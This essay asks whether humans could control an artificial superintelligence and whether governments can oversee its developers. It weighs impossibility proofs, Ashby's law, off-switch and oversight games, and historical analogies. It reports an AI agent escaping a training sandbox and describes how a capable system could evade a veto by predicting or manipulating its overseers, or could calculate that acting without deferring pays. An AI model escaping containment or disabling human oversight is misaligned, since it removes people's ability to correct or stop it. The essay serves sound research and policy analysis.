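# Can Humans Control an Artificial Superintelligence, and How Far Can Governments Oversee Its Developers?

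## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Few people think one exists yet, but several companies are openly trying to build one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists firms founded for that purpose, such as Safe Superintelligence, alongside large technology companies such as Meta and Alibaba.

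A common claim is that humans would have almost no control over an artificial superintelligence, so the only real option is for governments to regulate the companies that build it. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against building superintelligence, made a similar argument to Canadian members of parliament. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, he described preventing the creation of superintelligence as the first step, and the race to build it as something government can act on now.

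The reply sounds like one claim, but it contains three:

- (a) Humans could not control a system far more capable than they are.
- (b) People must therefore exercise whatever control they have earlier, over those who build the system.
- (c) Only governments can exercise that earlier control.

Claims (a) and (b) can be true or false independently. If engineers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, (a) would be false, but there might still be good reason to restrain its builders, because whoever controlled it would hold enormous power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this raw power is the fundamental danger, more than the possibility of a system escaping control. If (a) is true, the remaining chance lies in (b), though people may not take it.

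(c) does not follow from (b) either, since a company can also decide not to build. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company did so "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage is probably the best argument for (c), because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on, so perhaps only a body with power over all of them can make a stop last. OpenAI instead proposes that developers agree on shared limits, but its proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

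### How large a gap?

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), it covers any intellect that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) uses the term for future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the tasks people do.

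These wordings are broad. Amadori and colleagues note that experts use "superintelligence" both for an AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

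So the truth of (a) may depend on the capability gap, which is how much more capable the system is than its overseer (the person or weaker AI that judges its work). A team of experts might manage a system slightly better than they are but be unable to control the one Wang describes. There is no agreed unit for measuring the gap. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but Constantin points out that the company has not said what score the first limit should be.

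### Control, alignment and oversight

Control here means the ability to make a system do something, stop doing it or never start, whether or not the system would choose to. A system is aligned when its own aims match what people intend. Writers often conflate the two. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the "control problem" in its narrow sense is how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system, and in its wide sense how they can make sure that AI turns out well for them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on the legal status of AI, distinguishes whether humans could contain or deactivate the system from whether its goals would remain consistent with human values. Someone who calls the control problem solvable may mean only that the system's goals can be kept consistent with human values.

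An example from Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, shows how an AI can become more aligned with a person's interests while the person loses control over it. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and he describes four kinds of control, each of which gives the passenger less say than the one before. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being told to, because it has judged that a workout would do them good.

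OpenAI's leaders now accept the same point about their own work. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even with perfect alignment, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

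Alignment still matters to anyone who wants control, because a system that shares people's aims has less reason to resist them. Yampolskiy divides the proposed methods into capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits the harm a system can do, through restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires. Motivational control shapes what the system wants. He says most researchers regard capability control as a temporary measure at best, and that designers probably have to build in motivational control while they are designing the system.

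*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This shifts attention from the machine to the people. Under that definition, a society might keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling its AI systems. It could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control, and through systems far below superintelligence. This is a useful correction, but claim (a) concerns control over the system itself. The paper also observes that control comes in degrees and is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and both points apply to claim (a).

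Oversight means watching and judging what a system or a company does, with some power to correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly define it as monitoring and intervening, and they separate it into three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient. A system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, and can order that retraining. At every layer, the overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs is part of the decision chain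 but provides no oversight.

### Four strengths of control

People can hold a system more or less tightly, and claim (a) means something different at each grip:

1. Directing every action. A crane operator moves each lever. A programmer who approves every command of an AI coding agent before it runs comes close to this.
2. Vetoing or switching off. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal lets the learner drive and stops the car when necessary.
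3. Setting limits within which the system acts. An office gives an AI agent access to the calendar and no access to the bank account, and does not watch each appointment it makes.
4. Deciding whether anyone builds it at all. A town council refuses permission for a chemical plant.

Engineers already use distinctions like these. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, describes four modes of oversight. In one, a person must be able to override a normally stable system and take control. In another, "human-in-command", people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for raising an alarm, and the AI operates only within them.

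Direction is the first strength of control that humans lose, well before AI becomes superintelligent. Someone who chooses a chess engine's moves cannot also get its best play, because anyone able to choose those moves would not need the engine. But that person can still stop the engine by shutting the laptop. Losing one strength of control therefore does not necessarily mean losing the next, and an overseer can hold a real veto while taking no part in most decisions.

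*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the usual argument that the veto would not survive a much larger gap in intelligence, drawing on statements by people who debate AI risk. The argument has three steps: first, AI passes human-level intelligence; second, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones; third, humans therefore cannot control it, bargain with it or contest it, and so are open to manipulation. The argument depends mostly on the second step. An off-switch is useful only if someone notices the need for it, reaches it in time and remains willing to press it, and a system that predicts people well could interfere at any of those points. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) account for this worry mathematically by defining a version of corrigibility for shutdown. Corrigibility requires an AI to follow its overseer's instructions without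 inappropriately influencing them. They prove that a system with the shutdown version of this property shuts down appropriately, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. Developers would still have to build a superintelligence that has the property.

Limits have a similar problem, since a more capable system may find gaps that its designers missed. Even an agent that few would call superintelligent escaped a sandbox at OpenAI.

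The decision whether to build is a different kind of control. A system that does not exist cannot resist, deceive or persuade anyone, so (a) does not apply to this strength of control, which fails for human reasons such as rivalry and secrecy. OpenAI took that view in 2023, when it wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. But if AI systems come to design their own successors, systems that are already running will make part of the decision to build.

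The defensible part of (a), then, is that once a far more capable system is running, people could not reliably direct it, veto it or hold it to limits against its own aims. This is a narrower claim than "no control".

### Who controls what today

Users, developers and regulators currently have very unequal control over AI. A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers.

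A user can direct a model by typing instructions and can end a session at will, but this stops only that conversation, and the same model goes on answering everyone else. Users also work within bounds that others have set. In its 2023 post, OpenAI proposed that the public should decide those bounds democratically and that individuals should have a lot of control within them, but it added that nobody yet knew how to design such a mechanism.

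The developer holds all four strengths at once, at least in principle. It decides whether to train a model, which aims to train into it and what users may ask of it, and it can withdraw the model from its own servers. It loses much of that power if it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) distinguishes a limit on how capable a system may become from a limit on who may have access to it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access according to capability, and the limit on capability is the only safety measure left.

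A state rarely acts on the model directly; it acts on people and companies. Unlike a user or a single developer, it can bind every developer in its territory, including unwilling ones. *From Slaves to Synths?* observes that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that someone can enforce them. A state can enforce them against a company because it has offices, bank accounts and directors who fear penalties, but a system running outside human control has none of these. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresees "sovereign agents" with no human owner, whose weights will not sit in "any single place that a human can pull the plug on". A regulator's ordinary tools would not work against such an agent, which is a large part of (b)'s appeal.

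### Where AI stands, and who disagrees

As of December 2026, AI contributes substantially to work that only experts could do before. Over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and near-simultaneous proofs that major classes in algebraic complexity theory are distinct. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

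Developers also use AI to build AI. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect that by March 2028 AI systems working with the company's own researchers may do "a significant fraction" of its research, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If the human share shrank to little or nothing, this would become recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Wang doubts that people could keep control of an unconstrained version of that, too. He describes superintelligence as arriving soon. Elon Musk has declared that it is already here, as the Israeli news site Walla reported in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן*, but the term is not generally used that way.

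Opinion on control divides roughly into four camps. Some hold that control is impossible. An article in Scientific American argues that AI will become harder to understand as it approaches superintelligence, and that safeguards that only probably work are not enough. Many people at AI developers see control as an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and in 2023 OpenAI called how to make a superintelligence safe "an open research question". Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect institutions to keep control because capability is not the same as power. A fourth camp distrusts the state as controller. In response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the libertarian Mises Wire doubted that a government able to control today's systems could control their "adult version".

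Much policy depends on (a). Amadori and colleagues describe one group who expect the first actor with superintelligence to dominate all others, and another who expect humanity to lose control of it and perhaps die out. The groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. Anyone who expects the operators to succeed has a reason to build it first, while anyone who expects them to fail has a reason to stop everybody from building it.

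The evidence is indirect because there is no superintelligence to test, and a failed test might not allow a second. Mathematical proofs can show that no method works in every possible case, but some method might still work for a particular system. Comparisons with animals, companies and states involve real gaps in ability or power, but in none of them is the stronger party a machine that the weaker one designed. Experiments provide closer evidence. Researchers measure how well a weaker judge supervises a stronger system, but the stronger system is always one that people can already build. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on such methods only in limited scenarios, and no documented case of a leading developer using them in production. Incidents with present systems show which failures occur, but they are weaker evidence of whether the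 remedies that worked would work again across a larger gap in ability.

The evidence on (b) and (c) is more familiar. It consists of governments' legal powers, their enforcement of past laws against technology companies, and the results of inspection in other industries. All of it involves real regulators and real companies, but those companies mostly sold products that could not plan around an inspector or help design their own successors.

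## Mathematical arguments about controlling a more capable system

Several authors say they have proved that humans cannot control a superintelligence. A valid proof would establish claim (a) without further evidence. Most of them rely on a theorem from the 1930s about what one computer program can determine about another. The theorem is correct, but it supports much less of (a) than they suggest.

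### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to build a checker that takes any program and its input and always predicts correctly, in finite time, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist.

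Suppose a checker could predict, for every program, whether it will finish or loop forever. Then someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop at once if the checker predicted that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up his own entry and does the reverse.

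In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a question concerns a program's behaviour, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no single checker can answer it correctly for every program. Examples include "Does this program ever print the letter X?" and "Does this agent ever harm anyone?" The result does not cover questions about the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to check.

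### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to AI. In their model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the result. People can contain the machine if they have a strategy that blocks it whenever R would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. That requires a checker, which they call Harm, that returns "true" or "false" for any program and input. The proof that Harm cannot exist is short:

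1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Take any program T with any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and, if T finishes, runs a routine that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and only then.
5. Running Harm on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T finishes. This works for every T and I, so it solves the halting problem.
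6. Turing proved that nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program and that the world may present it with any input. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case. The Max Planck Society titled its press summary *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim.

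### What the proof leaves open

None of the six steps involves intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to a phone app as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, because learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to foresee. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support that doubt. It cannot show that control gets harder as the capability gap grows, which is claim (a).

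The theorem also concerns all possible programs, while engineers need to know about the one they are building. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

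The definition of containment is also demanding. It requires the strategy to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. If the strategy only had to block harmful actions, the impossibility result would no longer hold, because a checker could allow only what it can prove safe and block everything else. Such a checker would also block a lot of useful work. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the best practical outcome is an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

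One of their examples now counts against their argument. To show how hard such questions are in practice, they point to "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping. In 2021 nobody knew the champion among programs with five internal states. Researchers had tried for years to analyze about 40 remaining candidates, and one expert had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a computer-checked proof that establishes, for each of 181,385,789 programs, whether it ever stops. Automatic methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

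The same paper also shows how hard it can be to predict whether a chosen program will stop. One program with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim about prime numbers, is false. Another, with 744 states, stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so predicting whether it stops is as hard as settling that hypothesis. A third has 748 states, and the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether it stops, assuming they are consistent. Frontier models are far larger than any of these programs, so verifying a chosen system may be out of reach even though it is possible in principle.

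Limiting how long a system runs removes the undecidability. Today's neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass always finishes, and Melo and colleagues point out that someone could in principle test every possible input. In practice, there are far too many to test. Forty characters of text, at eight bits each, allow about 10^96 different inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

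*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the undecidability returns with agents, because a model called repeatedly until it produces a stop signal may never stop. A counter that halts the agent after a set number of steps solves this. A second program, the judge, can then check each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. But Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm.

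Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence under such restrictions would not be worth having, because problems like epidemics and climate change need a system that can run any program on data from the whole world. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary, so an AI could solve them without running arbitrary programs. Current practice partly supports Alfonseca and colleagues, since coding agents already routinely write and run new programs. But a time limit on each run would keep the behaviour of those programs decidable.

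In the newest version of the argument, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that perfect alignment and full control of sufficiently general agents are unattainable. They then propose keeping some looser control by having many different agents counterbalance one another. Their argument, like the earlier versions, is against guaranteed control and leaves room for weaker control.

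### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy tries to show more broadly that, for each of his four kinds of control, nobody can have both complete safety and complete control. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who distinguishes two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to show impossibility in the first sense, but most of his argument supports only the second.

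His case against explicit control, in which the machine carries out orders literally, comes closest to a proof. If a machine is ordered to "Disobey!", it fails to follow the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This argument is valid, but it shows only that no machine can follow every order, including contradictory ones, and neither can a human employee. It doesn't prevent the self-driving car from stopping when the passenger tells it to. His practical objection, that literal obedience is dangerous when orders are ambiguous or malicious, is stronger, though it is a reasonable judgement about risk rather than a proof.

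Delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for people, fails for a different reason. Yampolskiy discusses Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". He replies that these improved humans would be different people with different values, so present humans would be handing the future to someone else. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must by definition have different values from ours, or it would be useless. This does not follow, since a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

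He treats implicit and aligned control, where the machine interprets what people mean, as compromises between the other two. He argues that as the machine's capability rises, its autonomy rises and human control falls, so people can only trade one for the other. He does not derive either trend from axioms.

Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on the standard he sets. He analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that where extinction is possible there is "no such thing as partial safety", so a single gap counts as failure. But he also grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and that a system balanced between control and autonomy could be very beneficial with only limited risk. Policymakers would want to know how large that risk is, but they can't learn this from his proofs.

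### An argument from definitions

In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019), Caleb Rudnick argues that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. His ten-step argument reduces to three claims. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. So if a human limited it, it would not be a superintelligence, which is a contradiction.

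The argument depends almost entirely on the second claim, which an example from nature seems to refute. A parasitic fungus, though far less intelligent than an ant, takes over the ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus can spread. Rudnick answers, correctly, that a case about ants cannot refute his claim because it covers only superintelligences, but this leaves the claim without much support. He writes that it is unknown why superintelligences should be the exception, and suggests that intelligence may cross some threshold beyond which only an equal can impose limits.

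He supports this mainly by comparison with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game without being at least as good at chess, and he thinks the same holds for controlling a superintelligence in the real world. He admits that a person might win by cheating, for instance by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes. Designers are in a somewhat similar position, because they choose the AI's resources, how much time it has and, if their methods work, its goals.

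Rudnick considers two further objections. The first is that developers could give an AI a goal while it is still weak, and it would have reason to keep that goal as it grew, just as Gandhi would refuse to press a magic button that made him willing to kill. The second is that a superintelligence might consent to human limits. He replies that neither is "significant" control, which must last as long as the system does. A goal might change, if only because a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, and the system could withdraw its consent at any time. He is right that consent is not control if control must hold whether or not the system agrees. But if control also requires a limit that can never fail, then no lock or prison provides it, and he is assuming that control is impossible rather than proving it.

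### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, is more informative because it deals in quantities. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out its consequences in a paper reprinted as Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

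V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of possibilities measured in bits, so each extra bit means twice as many possibilities. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, the way thick walls absorb changes in temperature. V(E) is the variety left over in whatever the regulator is meant to keep steady.

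Suppose a system can go wrong in 64 ways (6 bits), the operator has 8 responses (3 bits) and buffering absorbs 1 bit. Then V(E) is at least 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so the operator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. To reduce it to one, the operator would need 32 responses (5 bits).

Speed matters because capacity can be measured per second, as Ashby does in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. An AI agent that takes 100 actions a minute, each one of 16 possible kinds, would produce 400 bits a minute. A person who approves or rejects ten of these actions a minute would supply 10 bits, leaving at least 390 bits a minute unregulated. A faster agent would leave more unregulated.

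This is a serious argument against directing every action of a much faster system, but a weak one against a veto. The law assumes that one response to two different disturbances produces two different results. A fuse is an exception. It has only one response, but it protects a house against many kinds of fault because cutting the current ends them all in the same way. An off-switch could do the same for an AI, as long as it still works when somebody presses it. People can also add variety by using other machines to monitor the system, though how well weaker overseers do with such help has to be tested by experiment.

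Ashby also warned that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because the better it works, the fewer errors it has to respond to. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled slightly. That delay is harmless, but an overseer who learns only from visible failures could not correct a superintelligence until it had failed.

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant that the simplest fully successful regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. The inference is too quick, because a regulator needs to model only the features that affect what it regulates. A fuse designer, for example, needs to know about current and heat but not what the appliances are for.

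### The off-switch game

One mathematical result supports the human veto. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off-switch working. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human. It is considering one action but is not certain of the action's value to the human. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

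Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to that human yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

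Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot useful information, which it would lose by disabling the switch.

The incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the human becomes less reliable. Below, the more certain robot assigns a 0.95 probability that the action is good, and the fallible human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

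| Robot's belief (good / bad) | Human errors | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | none | −2 | 0 | 6 | defer |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | defer |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | none | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | defer |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 | act at once |

In the last row, deferring yields 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 from good actions that the human allows, minus 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 from bad ones that the human fails to stop. Only the two changes together remove the incentive. For the surer robot, it disappears at a human error rate of about 9.5%.

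A growing capability gap would probably worsen both numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off-switch in a self-driving car that is taking the child to preschool alone. A sufficiently capable system might see every human as equally unfit to control its off-switch.

The human gains when the robot acts on justified confidence, but can lose when the robot is overconfident. If the true odds are 0.60 to 0.40 and the robot believes they are 0.95 to 0.05, it acts and yields −2 on average, whereas deferring to the fallible human would have yielded 3.2. Designers could make the robot less sure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much doubt makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

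They also prove that if a robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ² × r − |μ| × p. The term r measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and p is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has an incentive to defer only when its doubt multiplied by the human's judgement is greater than its confidence multiplied by the chance of being overruled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to beliefs with any distribution and to any pattern of human error.

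The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot already aims to benefit the human. The result therefore shows how partial alignment can lead a system to accept a human veto, but not how to control a system with other aims.

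In the original game, the human also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Running old code on the new system does little damage, but running new code on the old system crashes it. If the assistant always waits for permission, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's aims, the best plan sometimes has the assistant act without giving the user a chance to stop it.

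Garber and colleagues prove that when the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse. They also prove that the AI has at least one optimal plan in which it never defers if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligence would be much closer to the second case. Telling people more would not reliably fix this, because in some of the games Garber and colleagues study, a better-informed human gives the AI reason to defer less often.

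### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game assumes a robot with the right kind of doubt. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead takes a trained AI as it is and adds a layer of control around it. At each step the AI either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only when the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose not to let the human override the AI when it plays, in order to model situations in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

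They prove three main results:

- **Autonomy that helps the AI does not hurt the human.** If switching from asking to playing at some point benefits the AI, it cannot leave the human worse off. This needs two assumptions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which one shared quantity tracks how much each player gains by changing strategy. And apart from that shared quantity, the human must not benefit from being asked more often.
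- **Safety with the least oversight is stable.** Suppose both players receive the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and charges for asking and overseeing. If any safe pair of strategies exists, then the safe pair with the least costly oversight is stable: neither player can do better by changing strategy alone while staying safe.
- **The cost to the task has a limit.** If each correction loses at most ε in performance, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times ε.

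The guarantee depends largely on its assumptions. When both players share a reward, whatever benefits the AI automatically benefits the human, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They also consider a case where the AI and the human each have a small private interest, worth at most κ per step. The human's loss then stays below 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ when γ = 0.99. Over a long run, a slight misalignment can therefore make the guarantee much weaker.

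In their first experiment, an AI had learned efficient routes across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The simulated human could not plan a route and only picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned when to ask the human, the human learned when to oversee the AI, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. The second experiment used 144 scenarios, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, but language models of equal size played the AI and the human, so there was no capability gap. The first experiment did have a gap, but the weaker player always recognised lava, while people overseeing a superintelligence might not recognise the danger at all.

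## Comparisons with animals, companies and states

No theorem settles whether people could control a superintelligence, so both sides argue largely from comparison. Those who doubt that people could do so point to animals, which have no control over what humans do. Those who expect people to keep control point to states and large companies, which are far more capable than any individual and still mostly obey the law. How well each comparison applies depends on what gave one party control and whether the same cause would operate with AI.

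### Gorillas, chimpanzees and babies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the worry the "gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide about forests and hunting, and gorillas can do nothing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control. Yampolskiy quotes a version in which people control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger, and might lose control to anything smarter than themselves.

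However, AI developers design AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows for this difference by imagining chimpanzees deciding whether to build humans. He says that they should be careful and so should we. But he calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", because humans will control much of the process of building AI systems and giving them power.

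Humans also did not gain their power over gorillas through intelligence alone. People shared Africa with gorillas for a very long time before guns, logging and large populations threatened them, and human brains changed little in that time. An AI system may not need as long to gain such power, because it starts with much of humanity's written knowledge and its developer can run many copies at once.

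Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, says there are hardly any examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by… less intelligent things" (quoted in Bowkis, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*). The exception he usually gives is a baby controlling its mother, which happens because evolution gave her a strong urge to respond when it cries. In 2025, Hinton suggested building something like a maternal instinct into AI.

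But a baby cannot make an unwilling mother do anything, so Hinton's exception is an example of alignment rather than control. The exception is also temporary, because the baby eventually catches up with its mother, while the gap between people and AI would probably widen.

### The slow chief executive

The physicist Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that people have meaningful control over a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks such control is essentially unattainable with a superintelligence, and illustrates why by comparing the people in charge to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times as fast as he does.

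A year passes at the company in about a week of this executive's time. A one-hour meeting with him takes up 50 company hours, and while he sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at the office. As Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but cannot wait for him, so they find bureaucratic ways to bypass him until the company effectively runs itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

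Like Ashby's law, the comparison is a stronger argument against directing every action than against vetoes and limits. Slow overseers can keep those by reserving a few important decisions for themselves. A company's board may meet only a few times a year, but it can still dismiss the chief executive or block a merger, and it hires auditors who do not report to management. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which people keep authority over objectives, operating boundaries and procedures for intervening but do not review each decision. This works only if they can recognise the important decisions in time and get some of their information from outside the system they are overseeing.

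The comparison also fails because a computer can suspend a program until a person has read its proposal and answered, whereas nobody can freeze a company's staff between meetings. Aguirre replies that competition puts any developer who does this at a disadvantage. Stopping an AI for every human decision gives up most of the speed that made it worth having. This is a strong reply, but it concerns rivalry between developers more than the intelligence of machines.

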